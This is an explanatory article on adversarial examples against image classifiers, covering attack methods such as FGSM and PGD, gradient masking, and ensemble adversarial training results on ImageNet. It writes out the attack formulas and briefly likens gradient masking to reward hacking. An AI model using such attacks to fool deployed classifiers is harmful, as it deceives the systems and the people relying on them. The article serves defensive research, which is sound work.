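# Ensemble adversarial training and input denoising as defences against adversarial examples

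## Adversarial examples, what attackers know, and two ways to defend

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda a gibbon after someone adds a faint pattern that people do not notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Among the defences researchers have proposed since, two date almost from the start: adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and input denoising, which cleans the image before it reaches the classifier. In 2017 the reference defence for large images was ensemble adversarial training, a variant of adversarial training that takes some of its examples from other, fixed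 models, and papers on denoising compared their results with it. Which approach did better, then and later, depended heavily on what the attacker in the test knew.

Most of these tests use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose usual version has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. The classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks from the Inception (v3, v4) and ResNet families, along with a hybrid, Inception ResNet v2. As a baseline, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that an ordinarily trained Inception v3 ranked the correct class first on 78.4% of unmodified validation images.

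### What counts as a slight change

The usual definition is crude but exact. An altered image x′ is admissible if

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the original, ε is the perturbation budget and ‖·‖∞, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may alter every pixel in the image, but none by more than ε. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a common budget on ImageNet is 16/256, a sixteenth of the full range, while 4/255 is a strict one. (Some papers write 16/255, or plain 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The difference is immaterial.) An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer; a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer.

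Real attackers don't have to keep their changes within a maximum-norm limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this kind of limit highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats. They still defend its use, because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right after the attack. Ideally the attack would be the worst one the budget allows, but nobody can compute that for networks of this size, so experimenters run the best attack they have. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower.

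### How to compute an attack

Let f be the classifier, x the image, y the correct class and L(f(x), y) the loss, which training reduces. The loss is small when f gives the correct class a high probability. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per pixel value, showing whether a small increase in that value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image, which the same software computes just as easily.

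The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves each pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, however steep the gradient is.

Step-LL, the single-step least-likely-class method, replaces the correct class with the class the model considers least likely, y_LL, and moves towards it:

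x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y_LL))

The minus sign is there because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for y_LL. FGSM and Step-LL are single-step attacks, so each uses one gradient.

A multi-step attack takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM, starts at x₀ = x and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

with a small step size α. Clip pulls any pixel value that has drifted more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keeps all values in the valid range. Step-LL has a multi-step version of the same kind.

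Projected gradient descent (PGD) is I-FGSM started from a random point inside the budget instead of from x itself. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the name is a little unfortunate, since I-FGSM also projects and follows gradients. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD prominent with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a model robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone. The experiments behind this conjecture used MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny (28×28 and 32×32 pixels).

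Taking several steps makes an attack much stronger, especially at larger budgets. In 2016 experiments by Kurakin and colleagues on an undefended Inception v3, the single-step attack Step-LL left accuracy at 30.8% with a budget of 2 (out of 255) and 29.5% with a budget of 16. The larger budget barely helped, presumably because one long step follows a slope that holds only near the starting point. The multi-step version reduced accuracy to 23.3% at a budget of 2 and 0.7% at 16, where it used 20 steps.

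### Why tiny changes add up

A linear model shows how an attack can do so much with so little. Suppose the classifier computes a score w·x, one weight per pixel value, and decides for the correct class when the score is positive. The most damaging change within the budget is to subtract ε · sign(w), which is exactly what FGSM does here:

w·(x − ε · sign(w)) = w·x − ε · Σ|wᵢ|

The score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If there are n pixel values and the average absolute weight is m, it falls by ε·m·n.

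Inception v3, for example, takes colour images of 299×299 pixels, so n = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. If the average absolute weight is 0.001 and ε = 16/256 = 0.0625, changing one pixel value lowers the score by about 0.00006 on average, but changing all of them lowers it by 0.0625 × 0.001 × 268,203 ≈ 16.8. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, an image with a score of 8 has a 99.97% probability of belonging to the correct class. After the attack, its score is about −8.8 and the probability is about 0.02%.

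A 28×28 greyscale image has only 784 pixel values, and with the same average weight and budget its score would fall by about 0.05, so the larger image's fall is due mostly to its size. Random noise has very little effect even on the large image. If each pixel value independently moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift (taking all weights to be of equal size) is about 0.03, some 500 times smaller than the attack's. This is why a classifier can tolerate quite heavy noise and still fail on a perturbation that nobody can see.

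In a linear classifier, small changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, at a budget of 0.25, and its accuracy dropped from 98.4% to 1%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a deep network's output bends more often along the line from an image to its FGSM version than along a line in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear near the image. The sum over many pixels is still a good explanation of why small budgets suffice, but it doesn't describe a deep network's errors exactly.

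### Transfer between models

All the formulas above need the gradient of f. An attacker without access to f can often still fool it, because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image computed to fool one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues already saw this between networks trained on different parts of a dataset. The attacker computes the example on their own source model and then uses it against the target.

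How often this works depends on the two models, the data and the attack, and ranges from a few per cent of examples to almost all of them, according to the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) ran Step-LL at 16/256 on 10,000 test images. An undefended Inception v3 was 30.4% accurate when the attack used the model's own gradients, and 56.2% accurate when the examples were made using Inception v4.

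The attack that does most damage to its source model need not be the one that travels best. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on a ResNet-50 at 16/255 and tried them on other undefended models, among them VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer. Converted from their success rates, the accuracy left was:

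| Attack, computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.8% | 45.4% | 67.2% | 88.1% |
| I-FGSM (10 steps) | 0.4% | 63.5% | 82.3% | 92.5% |

I-FGSM almost completely defeats the ResNet-50 but harms every other model in the table less than FGSM does. A plausible explanation is that its many small steps fit the perturbation to features specific to the source model.

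It is less settled why adversarial examples transfer between models. If two models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, then sign(w) for one is close to sign(w) for the other, and the linear argument carries over. But similar accuracy does not guarantee transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that more than 60% of examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier for handwritten digits, both over 98% accurate. On a specially constructed dataset, small perturbations still fooled both kinds of model, but each kind was vulnerable to a different perturbation, and fooling both at once required combining the two.

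### Four attackers

Attackers differ in what they know about the defended system. From least to most:

1. The oblivious attacker does not know that there is a defence, and computes the attack on the undefended classifier.
2. The black-box attacker without queries may know what kind of defence is in place, but not the target's weights, and cannot try anything out on the target. This attacker has to rely on transfer, often from several source models at once.
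3. The black-box attacker with queries also lacks the weights but can submit images and look at the answers, which may be full scores or only the winning label. The answers can serve to train an imitation of the target or to guide a search that needs no gradients.
4. The white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights and any preprocessing, and can design an adaptive attack, one built for this particular defence.

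The oblivious attacker ranks at the bottom because it knows nothing about the defence, though it may have every weight of the underlying classifier. The category comes from the "zero-knowledge adversary" that Carlini and Wagner (2017) used in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* as a minimum test that any defence ought to pass. Other researchers later cited it as a respectable standard. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, objected that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. By 2019, Carlini and colleagues reported that he and Wagner regretted not having been clearer and wanted people to stop citing them in support of that standard.

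Researchers disagree more seriously about whether black-box or white-box attackers matter more. Tramèr and colleagues agree that white-box security is the stronger and more desirable property, but consider black-box security a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed systems, whose owners can keep the weights private. Carlini and colleagues reply with Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century and which says that a defender should assume the enemy knows the design. A defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers drawn for each image, if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, but the algorithm itself does not qualify. They add that true white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. A black-box result is still informative for a company with a private model, but it holds only while the model stays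 private.

Papers use the term "black-box" in different ways. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, define a black-box attacker as one who sends queries to the model, but the black-box attackers in the ImageNet experiments of Tramèr and colleagues send none.

So a robustness figure means nothing unless the attacker is specified. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states the same rule for attack success rates. The choice of attacker can make even an undefended network look either hopeless or fairly robust. At a budget of about 16/256, the undefended Inception v3 has an accuracy of 0.7% against a white-box multi-step attack, about 30% against white-box Step-LL, 56.2% against Step-LL transferred from Inception v4, and 82.3% against I-FGSM transferred from a ResNet-50. The copies of the model and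 the test images differ somewhat between these experiments, but not nearly enough to explain that range.

### Two places to put a defence

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights, θ. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. E is the average over images and their labels. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current network and taking an ordinary training step on the resulting images, often mixed with clean ones.

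If the inner maximum were exact, a low value of the training objective would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget does much harm to a typical image. It is never exact, because the trainer approximates it with whatever attack the available compute allows. A 10-step attack needs ten gradients per image where FGSM needs one, which adds a lot of computation on ImageNet. But training against a weak attack can lead to gradient masking, where the network meets the training objective because its gradients become useless to the attack, while its errors remain.

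Input denoising leaves the classifier f as it is and puts a function D in front of it, so that the whole system is

f(D(x))

D should turn an adversarial image x′ into something that f classifies as it would the original. It can be as simple as JPEG compression or a median filter, or a neural network trained for the purpose, such as the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) that Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. Denoising is attractive because many adversarial perturbations look like fine-grained noise, which engineers have long known how to remove. However, the perturbations often have a substantial coarse component as well, which blurring reveals, according to the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues.

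Adversarial training requires a lot of computation during training but adds none when the model later classifies images. A denoiser can protect a classifier that somebody else has already trained, but it has to process every image, including clean ones, and can remove detail useful to the classifier.

Being unaware of the defence also means something different in each design. An adversarially trained network has no separate defence component, so an attacker unaware of the training would attack an ordinarily trained network instead, which is a transfer attack. With a denoiser, the oblivious attacker follows the gradient of L(f(x), y), and the white-box attacker follows that of L(f(D(x)), y). When D is a neural network, the second gradient is no harder to obtain than the first, because f(D(x)) is just a deeper network. Yet Liao and colleagues called attacks on f alone "white-box", and explained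 in a footnote that these attacks were oblivious by Carlini and Wagner's definition.

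## Why training on single-step attacks failed (2014 to early 2017)

Adversarial training needs a fresh attack for every batch of images, because the network keeps changing and old adversarial examples stop fitting it. Szegedy and colleagues had searched for their examples with a general-purpose optimiser, which was too slow to run inside a training loop. FGSM is far cheaper, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make adversarial training practical. Their objective gave equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version:

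½ L(f(x), y) + ½ L(f(x_FGSM), y)

On MNIST, at a budget of 0.25, this training raised a network's accuracy under FGSM from 10.6% to 82.1%. Training on random noise of the same size gave at most 13.8%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal. The trained network's accuracy was slightly lower, at 80.4%, when the FGSM examples came from the original, undefended network. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker without the trained network's weights did a little better than one who had them.

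### Scaling up to ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet in 2016, training an Inception v3 for 150,000 steps on 50 machines. Each machine handled 32 images per training step, 16 of them replaced by adversarial versions. A single-step attack therefore added 16 gradient computations to the 32 that training already needed. The 20-step attack they used for testing at a perturbation budget of 16 would have added 320, so each training step would have required about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

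They did try training on multi-step attacks, but gained no robustness and lost significant accuracy on clean images. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary. Others were slow to try multi-step training again. As late as November 2018, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) identified only two papers that had used it on ImageNet, and attributed this to the computation required.

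Single-step training made the network much more robust to the single-step attack Step-LL but barely helped against the multi-step version. Accuracy under white-box Step-LL at a budget of 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, to 77.6%. (Each training image had a random budget between 0 and 16, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget.) The multi-step version still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the undefended network.

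### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained on Step-LL instead of FGSM because FGSM's perturbations made images easier for an FGSM-trained network to classify. That network was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 87.0% accurate on FGSM adversarial images at a budget of 16.

Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct class to compute the perturbation, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the class from it. With Step-LL, which does not use the correct class, the effect disappeared, and a comparable network was 77.3% accurate on clean images and 72.0% on adversarial ones. The effect also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. They therefore advised against measuring robustness with FGSM.

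*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct class, and suggested that the network's gradients may also be a cause. After single-step training, the gradients at a clean image and at its adversarial version can point in slightly opposite directions, and the attack's step may then lower the loss instead of raising it.

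### The case for black-box safety

An attacker with the weights could still defeat the network. Kurakin and colleagues thought an attacker without the weights would have a harder time. They computed attacks at a budget of 16 on four undefended networks: two copies of Inception v3, a variant of it, and Inception v4. Of the examples that fooled one network, 47% to 59% also fooled another when made with FGSM, and 30% to 46% when made with I-FGSM. The multi-step version of Step-LL fooled its source model almost every time, but only 9% to 15% of those examples also fooled another network.

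Multi-step attacks transferred poorly, and the adversarially trained network resisted single-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the poor transfer provides "indirect robustness" against black-box attackers.

This inference assumes that single-step attacks are weaker when computed on another network than on the network under attack. The 73.9% covers only attacks computed on the network itself, whereas a black-box attacker has to use another network. The assumption was natural, since transferred attacks are much weaker against an undefended Inception v3, but the transfer experiment could not test it for adversarially trained networks because it included none.

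There was already some evidence against it from MNIST. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The network was 89.9% accurate when they computed the attack on the network itself, but 61.5% accurate when they computed it on a substitute trained to imitate the network's answers. When they raised the training budget to 0.3, the gap almost vanished (99.1% against 98.7%), and they concluded that training on large perturbations prevents the black-box attack. That seemed to support the ImageNet result, where the training budgets were also fairly large.

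The same paper named gradient masking and showed that examples computed on another model get around it. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, is an extreme case because it has no gradient. Tramèr and colleagues trained one that was 97.1% accurate on clean MNIST digits, and FGSM examples computed on a neural network transferred to it at a rate of 99%. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) points out that masking can also be accidental. A masked gradient may exist but be too small, too noisy or in the wrong direction.

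### Two ways to reach a low training loss

In May 2017 Tramèr and colleagues argued that single-step adversarial training produces gradient masking by itself. It replaces the worst perturbation in the min-max problem with the output of one gradient step:

min over θ of E[ L(fθ(x_FGSM), y) ]

A sufficiently flexible network can make this quantity small in two very different ways. One is to be robust, so that even the worst perturbation causes little loss:

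L(fθ(x_FGSM), y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ≈ 0

The other is to make the single-step attack bad at finding harmful perturbations that still exist:

L(fθ(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(fθ(x + δ), y)

Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum. FGSM extrapolates the slope at the image across the whole budget, so a loss that curves sharply near the image is enough to send its step in a poor direction.

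This takes very little curvature, as a toy example shows. An image has a single pixel value, which the attacker may change by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is 2 + 2δ. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is 4. Now suppose the loss has a small kink, so that it falls with slope −1 between −0.01 and 0.01 and still rises with slope 2 everywhere else. FGSM uses only the slope at 0, so it moves to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.03. The training loss on adversarial examples is now close to zero, but the classifier is almost as vulnerable as before, because the loss at δ = 1 is still 3.97.

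The weights θ affect the training objective in two ways, because they determine both how the network classifies the adversarial image and which adversarial image the attack produces. Each training step accounts only for the first effect and treats the adversarial image as fixed. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014, the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined, so gradient descent cannot take into account how changing the weights will change the attack.

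But the next step recomputes the attack using the new weights. If an update happens to bend the loss surface near the images, the next batch of adversarial examples will be easier to classify and the training loss will be lower. The adversarial term then has little influence on later updates, so nothing in the objective moves the network out of this degenerate minimum. This explains why a network would stay in such a minimum better than it explains why it would enter one. The evidence that real networks do enter one comes from experiments. Tramèr and colleagues compare the outcome to reward hacking, in which a learning system does well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

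Some networks avoid this problem. On MNIST, randomly blanking out input pixels during training reduced it in some cases, presumably by making the perturbations more varied. But doing this on ImageNet lowers accuracy a lot, so Tramèr and colleagues did not use it there.

### What happened to Inception v3

Tramèr and colleagues examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues to see which solution the ImageNet network had found. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss after the single-step attack Step-LL with the loss after a multi-step attack, which stood in for the unknown maximum. Step-LL reached on average 19% of the multi-step loss on a standard Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. (Their phrase "gets within 19%" of the optimum refers to this ratio, not a 19% shortfall.) For Inception ResNet v2, the figure fell from 17% to 8%. The training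 attack was therefore a poor approximation of the worst case even on the standard networks, and adversarial training made the approximation worse.

The attack's direction changed too. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which counts against the simpler explanation that training had flattened the loss and left hardly any gradient to follow.

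Adversarial training improved Inception v3's accuracy against black-box transfer attacks, but by far less than the white-box results suggested. Against white-box Step-LL at 16/256, the adversarially trained model was 73.4% accurate and the standard model 30.4%, a gain of 43 points. Against Step-LL examples computed on an undefended Inception v4, the accuracies were 63.7% and 56.2%, a gain of only 7.5 points.

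*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones as a sign of gradient masking, because a white-box attacker knows more about the model.

Adversarial training made the Step-LL attack itself weaker when the attack was computed on the trained network. Inception v4 had 60.8% accuracy on Step-LL examples computed on the standard Inception v3, and 68.9% on examples computed on the adversarially trained version. If the trained network had simply overfitted to the perturbations it saw in training, its examples should have fooled Inception v4 as often as the standard network's did.

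Tramèr and colleagues saw an extreme form of this on MNIST. The perturbations computed on one adversarially trained network often traced the outline of the digit. When the researchers raised the budget to 1, so that the perturbation completely replaced the image, the network still classified 43% of the inputs correctly.

### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. This is the idea behind R+FGSM, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced as a new single-step attack. It spends part of the budget, α, on a random step:

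x̃ = x + α · r

where r is +1 or −1 at random for each pixel value. The rest of the budget goes on an ordinary FGSM step from the new point:

x′ = x̃ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ L(f(x̃), y))

R+Step-LL does the same with Step-LL. Either attack still needs only one gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tried R+Step-LL on 10,000 test images with ε = 16/256 and α = ε/2, alongside a version of Step-LL that takes two gradient steps. Converted from their error rates, the white-box accuracies were:

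| Attack | Inception v3, standard | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, standard | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 30.4% | 73.4% | 49.3% | 78.6% |
| R+Step-LL | 20.0% | 35.2% | 43.7% | 62.5% |
| Two-step Step-LL | 13.7% | 41.7% | 30.1% | 58.4% |

Adding a random first step to the attack removed more than half of the adversarially trained Inception v3's apparent robustness. It also made the attack more damaging to the standard networks, which is surprising because it would weaken the attack on a perfectly linear model. On such a model, with α = ε/2, every pixel value that first moved the wrong way would return to its starting point, so the attack would have only half the effect on average. Even ordinary training therefore seems to leave some misleading curvature near the images.

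The comparison with the two-step attack is stronger evidence that the training failed. R+Step-LL takes its first step in a random direction, while the two-step attack follows the gradient for both steps. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, R+Step-LL reduced accuracy to 35.2% and the two-step attack reduced it to 41.7%, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide for the first step than a random direction.

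The toy example behaves the same way. Two gradient steps of 0.5 go first to δ = −0.5 and then back to 0, where the loss is 2. A random first step of 0.5 lands outside the kink on either side, and the next gradient step ends at δ = 1 or δ = 0, for an average loss of about 3. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, however, the two-step attack remained stronger, so the masking was less severe.

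R+Step-LL is mainly useful to a white-box attacker, because the random step makes its examples transfer less well. When the examples were computed on Inception v4, the adversarially trained Inception v3 had 68.6% accuracy against R+Step-LL and 63.7% against plain Step-LL.

Training on the stronger attack, R+FGSM, was not enough either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and got over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM, but 18.0% under 20-step PGD. In 2020, other researchers did make single-step training with a random start work, after tuning the step sizes. Researchers still study the failure, now called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD collapsing to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM climbs rapidly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural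 Networks* (2025) found that, before the collapse, the attack step already lowers the loss on a few training images, much as FGSM does in the toy example.

Training on a stronger attack could avoid the degenerate minimum, but it would take many times as much computation. Tramèr and colleagues chose ensemble adversarial training, which takes less computation and uses examples from other models, because the network being trained cannot weaken those examples.

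## Ensemble adversarial training and its ImageNet results (2017)

Ensemble adversarial training changes one thing about single-step adversarial training, namely which model the adversarial examples come from. Some still come from the network in training. The others come from classifiers that finished their training earlier and whose weights stay fixed. As Tramèr and colleagues carried it out on ImageNet, the procedure is:

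1. Choose two or three classifiers that are already trained. Their weights never change.
2. Take a batch of clean training images with their correct labels.
3. Pick a source model at random, either the network in training, in its current state, or one of the fixed classifiers.
4. Compute Step-LL examples on that source model for half of the images in the batch.
5. Put these examples in place of the clean originals and keep the correct labels.
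6. Take one ordinary training step on the network in training, then return to step 2.

Ensemble adversarial training produces one ordinary network. The fixed classifiers are used only during training, so classifying an image takes no longer than it would without the defence. The name is a little misleading, because "ensemble" usually means several models that vote on each answer, but here it refers to the source models.

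The recipe builds on one by Kurakin and colleagues, who also replaced half of each batch with adversarial images. Their loss function gives an adversarial image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so the adversarial half of a batch has 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of the total weight. They found that this mixture worked better on ImageNet than batches of only adversarial images, which other researchers had used on smaller datasets.

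### Why the other models stay fixed

Let x′ₛ be the Step-LL example computed on source model s. If there are n source models, including the network fθ itself, the adversarial part of the training objective is the average

(1/n) · Σₛ E[ L(fθ(x′ₛ), y) ]

When s is the network itself, the weights θ determine both the example x′ₛ and its classification, which makes the degenerate minimum possible. If s is instead a fixed model, x′ₛ does not depend on θ. Curving the loss surface near the image then changes the gradient of fθ but not x′ₛ, so the network can lower this part of the loss only by classifying x′ₛ correctly.

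The toy example with one pixel value shows the difference. The loss rises with the perturbation δ except in a tiny kink around zero, which makes FGSM step to δ = −1, where the loss is only 0.03. A fixed source model whose own loss rises with δ gives δ = 1 whether or not the trained model has the kink. The trained model's loss at δ = 1 is 3.97 with the kink and 4 without it, so the kink barely helps, and training has to reduce the loss at δ = 1.

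The incentive to mask gradients doesn't disappear completely, because the network still supplies one n-th of the adversarial batches. A fixed source model also doesn't change as the network trains. Its examples are useful only to the extent that they transfer, and even then they may be far from the worst perturbation for the current weights. Tramèr and colleagues expected transfer to make them good enough. A low training loss means that the network resists attacks computed on its source models. Experiments were needed to find out whether it would also resist attacks computed on other models.

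Tramèr and colleagues also considered training a second network to generate the adversarial examples, as Baluja and Fischer had suggested in 2017. They thought this would need careful tuning, because either the generator or the classifier could overpower the other, and the pair could then settle in a similar degenerate minimum.

### Three networks and what they cost to train

Tramèr and colleagues trained two Inception v3 networks and one Inception ResNet v2 in this way. The number of sources in the names below includes the network being trained.

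| Network in training | Fixed source models |
|---|---|
| Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) |
| Inception v3, four sources | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers), Inception ResNet v2 |
| Inception ResNet v2, three sources | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

All three networks faced attacks from the same holdout models: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. None of these has exactly the same architecture as a training source, but the 101-layer holdout is a deeper version of the 50-layer ResNet v2 that generated training examples for both Inception v3 networks. The Inception ResNet v2 had no plain ResNet among its sources, so its test was more demanding in this respect.

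Tramèr and colleagues trained on 50 machines, as Kurakin and colleagues had. The fixed models took up memory, so each machine handled 16 images per training step instead of 32. The two Inception v3 networks needed 450,000 steps, or about 280 passes through the training data, compared with 150,000 steps and 187 passes for Kurakin and colleagues' single-step-trained network. Tramèr and colleagues attributed the slower progress to the smaller batches and to the adversarial examples, which were harder to classify. The Inception ResNet v2 took 175 passes, compared with about 160 for a baseline network.

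Much of the work of computing adversarial examples could in principle be avoided. A fixed model always has the same gradient at the same image, so one could compute these gradients once for the whole training set and store them. Single-step adversarial training on a batch of 16 images needs 8 extra gradients. With stored gradients, a network trained with three sources would need those 8 only in every third batch, when the network itself is the source, or 2.7 per batch on average. With four sources, the average would be 2.

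Storing the gradients would not take much space. Step-LL uses only the sign of each gradient value, which is one bit, and the same signs work for any perturbation budget. An Inception v3 image has 268,203 pixel values, so its signs take up about 34 kilobytes, and the signs for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take up about 40 gigabytes per fixed model. A harder problem is that ImageNet training usually crops and distorts each image at random, so a stored gradient would no longer match the image. Tramèr and colleagues did not store gradients in their experiments.

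Ensemble adversarial training also requires training the fixed models first, as *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) points out. This mattered little on ImageNet because TensorFlow-Slim, a public software library, already offered standard trained versions of the Inception networks. Someone working with a private dataset would have to train the fixed models themselves.

### Accuracy under attack

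Tramèr and colleagues tested each network against 20 transfer attacks. They computed five attacks (Step-LL, R+Step-LL, FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD) on each of the three holdout models, and on all three together, with a budget of 16/256. The last column of the table gives each network's accuracy under the most damaging of the 20. Clean accuracy is for the full test set, and the other two columns are for 10,000 randomly chosen images. All figures are converted from error rates.

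| Network | Training | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | standard | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3 | single-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, three sources | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3 | ensemble, four sources | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | standard | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
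| Inception ResNet v2 | single-step adversarial | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | ensemble, three sources | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Ensemble adversarial training gave the best accuracy against transfer attacks for both architectures. The worst transfer attack lowered the standard Inception ResNet v2's accuracy by 24.8 percentage points from its clean level, but lowered the ensemble-trained version's by only 6.8 points. Ensemble adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by 0.6 points for this network and about 2 points for Inception v3.

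However, single-step adversarial training alone produced more than half of the improvement. It raised Inception v3's accuracy under the worst transfer attack by 10.4 points, and switching to three sources added another 6.8. For Inception ResNet v2, the two gains were 9.9 and 7.5 points.

The 20 attacks include PGD, but FGSM transferred best, and R+Step-LL and the multi-step attacks contributed little to the result. Computing an attack on all three holdout models at once made it no stronger than attacking them one at a time. The figures in the last column therefore come from a single-step attack computed on an ordinarily trained network. This attack is similar to those the defended network was trained on, except that the source models were new and FGSM uses the correct class where Step-LL uses the least likely one.

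"Worst" here also means the worst attack overall, not the worst for each image. Two attacks that each fool a third of the images may fool partly different ones, so an attacker who can try several versions of each image could fool more than the table shows. However, the results varied little with smaller budgets or other holdout models, and examples computed on the four-source Inception v3 did not defeat the three-source one.

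### Is it the fixed sources or their variety?

Fixed source models could help by decoupling the examples from the network being trained and by making the examples more varied. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that decoupling was the main benefit, because adding a fourth source had little effect on Inception v3. Accuracy under the worst transfer attack rose from 66.0% to 66.6%. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference could easily be chance. The model trained with the fourth source was also 13.3 points less accurate under white-box Step-LL.

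The ImageNet comparison can't separate the effect of decoupling from that of variety, because moving from no fixed source to two introduces both, and no ImageNet network had a single fixed source. Tramèr and colleagues did train such networks on MNIST. For each of four architectures, A to D, they compared single-step adversarial training with ensemble training on one fixed model of the same architecture, and on three fixed models of different architectures. A, B and C are convolutional networks, and B also blanks out input pixels at random during training. D has only fully connected layers. The next table gives each network's accuracy under the worst of 12 transfer attacks at a budget of 0.3, again converted from error rates. Its second column measures gradient masking after single-step training by giving the loss from FGSM as a share of the loss from a strong multi-step attack.

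| Architecture | FGSM loss share after single-step training | Single-step training | One fixed source | Three fixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 89.2% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| B | 8% | 91.1% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| C | 0% | 70.7% | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| D | 16% | 67.5% | 61.4% | 70.2% |

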